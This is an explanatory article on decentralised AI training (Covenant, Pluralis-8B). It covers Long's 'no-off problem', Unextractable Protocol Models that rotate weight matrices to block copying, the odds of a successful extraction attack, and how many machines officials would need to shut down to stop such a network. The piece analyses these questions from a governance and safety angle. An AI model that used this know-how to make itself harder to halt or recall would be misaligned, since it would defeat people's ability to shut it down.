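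The two pooled runs also differed in how easily someone could have noticed a problem during training. Covenant's validator measured whether an update improved the model's text prediction. That would catch a broken or lazy participant, but not a model that was learning to do something dangerous. Outsiders could test the published checkpoints for dangerous abilities, though only as often as the team released them. Pluralis monitored each machine's performance and the run's overall progress, and displayed some of this on a public dashboard. Only Pluralis could have combined the stages to test what the model could do.

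If one contributor had sabotaged the model, investigators would probably have found it easier to identify the culprit at Covenant than at Pluralis. Each Covenant participant uploaded its update separately, so investigators could have compared the files from a given round if somebody had kept them. At Pluralis, each machine's training changes stayed on that machine until averaging mixed its weights with everyone else's.

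Correcting the fault could have meant returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding everyone's work since then. OpenAI could make that decision about its own research model without consulting anyone. Covenant AI could have ordered a similar restart, but participants who disagreed could have kept the version they had. Pluralis's contributors couldn't have kept a working version, because none of them had a complete model.

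### The no-off problem

Pluralis-8B could have been much harder to stop if outsiders had run every stage and no company had controlled admission. Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, considered such systems in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). The no-off problem is that no single party can halt a model that many people have trained together. If a government ordered one participant to leave, the others would carry on.

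Long doesn't think this objection is decisive. He argues that a collective project would still be less risky overall than the present system, because it would develop models in the open, share decisions and give more people access. Openness could help people notice a problem, but it would do much less to help them stop it, particularly if the participants disagreed about whether it was serious.

Financial incentives could make it harder for contributors to agree to stop the network. Pluralis wants contributors to earn money when people use the model they helped to train. This works only if no contributor can copy the whole model and offer it for less elsewhere. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent copying. If it worked, people could use the model only through the network, and every contributor would lose income when the network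 stopped.

### Models that nobody can copy

Even if a model is split into stages, an attacker could copy it by rejoining the network under different names and saving a different stage each time. An Unextractable Protocol Model prevents this by repeatedly changing the stages so that those saved at different times don't fit together.

In a simple example, the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The network then picks a random number, 3, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages become 18 and 2/3, which still multiply to 12. Next, the network picks 5, and the stages become 90 and 2/15, which again multiply to 12. An attacker who saved the first stage as 18 and later saved the second as 2/15 would get 2.4 instead of 12, so the combined copy would be useless.

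A real network uses large matrices, which are tables of numbers, in place of single numbers. If V holds the last weights of one stage and U the first weights of the next, the network chooses a random matrix T that has an inverse and makes two changes:

- V becomes V × T
- U becomes T⁻¹ × U

T and T⁻¹ cancel when the two stages run together, so the model's outputs don't change. The two machines then discard T. An attacker with stages from different times would need the product of all the matrices used in between, but would know at most the last one. New machines also have to wait two time steps before joining, so that nobody can move between stages quickly enough to work out the missing matrix.

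Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to collect a usable model. Let p be the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages, and T here the number of time steps. The approximate chance of success is:

- without the changes: (p × R × T)ˢ
- with the changes: (T − 2) × (3 × p × R)ˢ

Suppose a model has 20 stages with five copies of each, and the attacker controls 1 percent of the machines. Without the changes, the first formula gives the attacker a 100 percent chance of success after 20 time steps. With them, the attacker's chance over a million time steps is about three in 100 billion.

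This protection depends on the attacker having few machines compared with the number of stages. If every machine in the network is in use, p × R equals the attacker's number of machines divided by the number of stages. The second formula therefore offers no reassurance once the attacker has a third as many machines as there are stages. For a model with seven stages, like Pluralis-8B, that takes three machines. The attack might still fail, because three machines couldn't hold all seven stages at once, but a large company or a government could supply far more. A group that held a copy of every stage at once could also assemble the whole model.

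The tests used two small existing models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with roughly half a billion and one billion weights. With 32-bit numbers, the models predicted text almost exactly as well after 10,000 changes as before. With less precise numbers, small rounding errors built up, and the researchers had to control them. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by 3 percent and used 10 percent more GPU memory. The method lengthened training time by 1.6 percent.

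The researchers also tried to repair a model made from mismatched stages by training it further, which took at least 60 percent of the text needed to train a model from scratch. A thief would therefore save at most 40 percent of that training, which isn't much when open-weight models are free to download. It could be worth having if the network's model were well ahead of every open one.

At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes would take about three and a half days. A run as long as Pluralis-8B's 40 days would involve about 115,000 changes. The larger of the two test models is also only about an eighth the size of Pluralis-8B. These results make the method plausible for small models, but they don't show how well it would work in a long public run with attackers trying to defeat it.

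### Harder to copy and harder to stop

Unlike open weights, which anyone can copy and nobody can recall, an unextractable model exists only in the network that runs it. If the network stops, nobody is left with a usable copy, but stopping it may require many people to cooperate.

The number of machines officials would have to shut down depends on how many copies of each stage there are. The network needs only one working copy of every stage, so officials would have to remove all the copies of at least one. Suppose there are seven stages with ten copies of each, and officials can shut down half of the machines at once without knowing which stage each one holds. Their chance of removing every copy of some stage would be less than 1 percent. If they could shut down 90 percent of the machines, it would be about 99 percent. Even then, the network could keep working if spare machines replaced the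 missing ones before the last copy of a stage disappeared.

The participants could also agree to stop, and the software could include a rule for this, such as pausing the model if a third of them vote to. That would let a minority act in an emergency, but an attacker with enough machines could use the same rule to shut down a harmless model. Requiring a larger share of the votes would reduce the risk of sabotage but make a real emergency stop slower.

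If the network did lose every copy of one stage, the model might be impossible to restore, because an old backup of that stage wouldn't fit the current versions of the others. The participants would need backups of all seven stages from the same moment, and those backups would give thieves another target. A successful shutdown could therefore be more permanent than removing an open model from Hugging Face, which anyone with a remaining copy could restore.

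Unlike open weights, the network would also let a correction to the model reach all users at once, because everyone would be using the same version. But the participants would first have to agree on the correction, and some might resist one that made the model less popular.

All of this assumes nobody controls the software that assigns machines to stages. Long and colleagues leave that job to "the protocol", but somebody has to operate the protocol or write software that runs without an operator. For Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer assigned the machines, and Pluralis could have shut the Authorizer down. An unextractable model with an Authorizer would be easier to recall than an open model, because the company could stop it and no outsider would have a complete copy. Avraham and colleagues say their general goal is a protocol that needs no central orchestration. If Pluralis reaches that goal and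 also makes the weights unextractable, it will have removed the control points that could have stopped Pluralis-8B.
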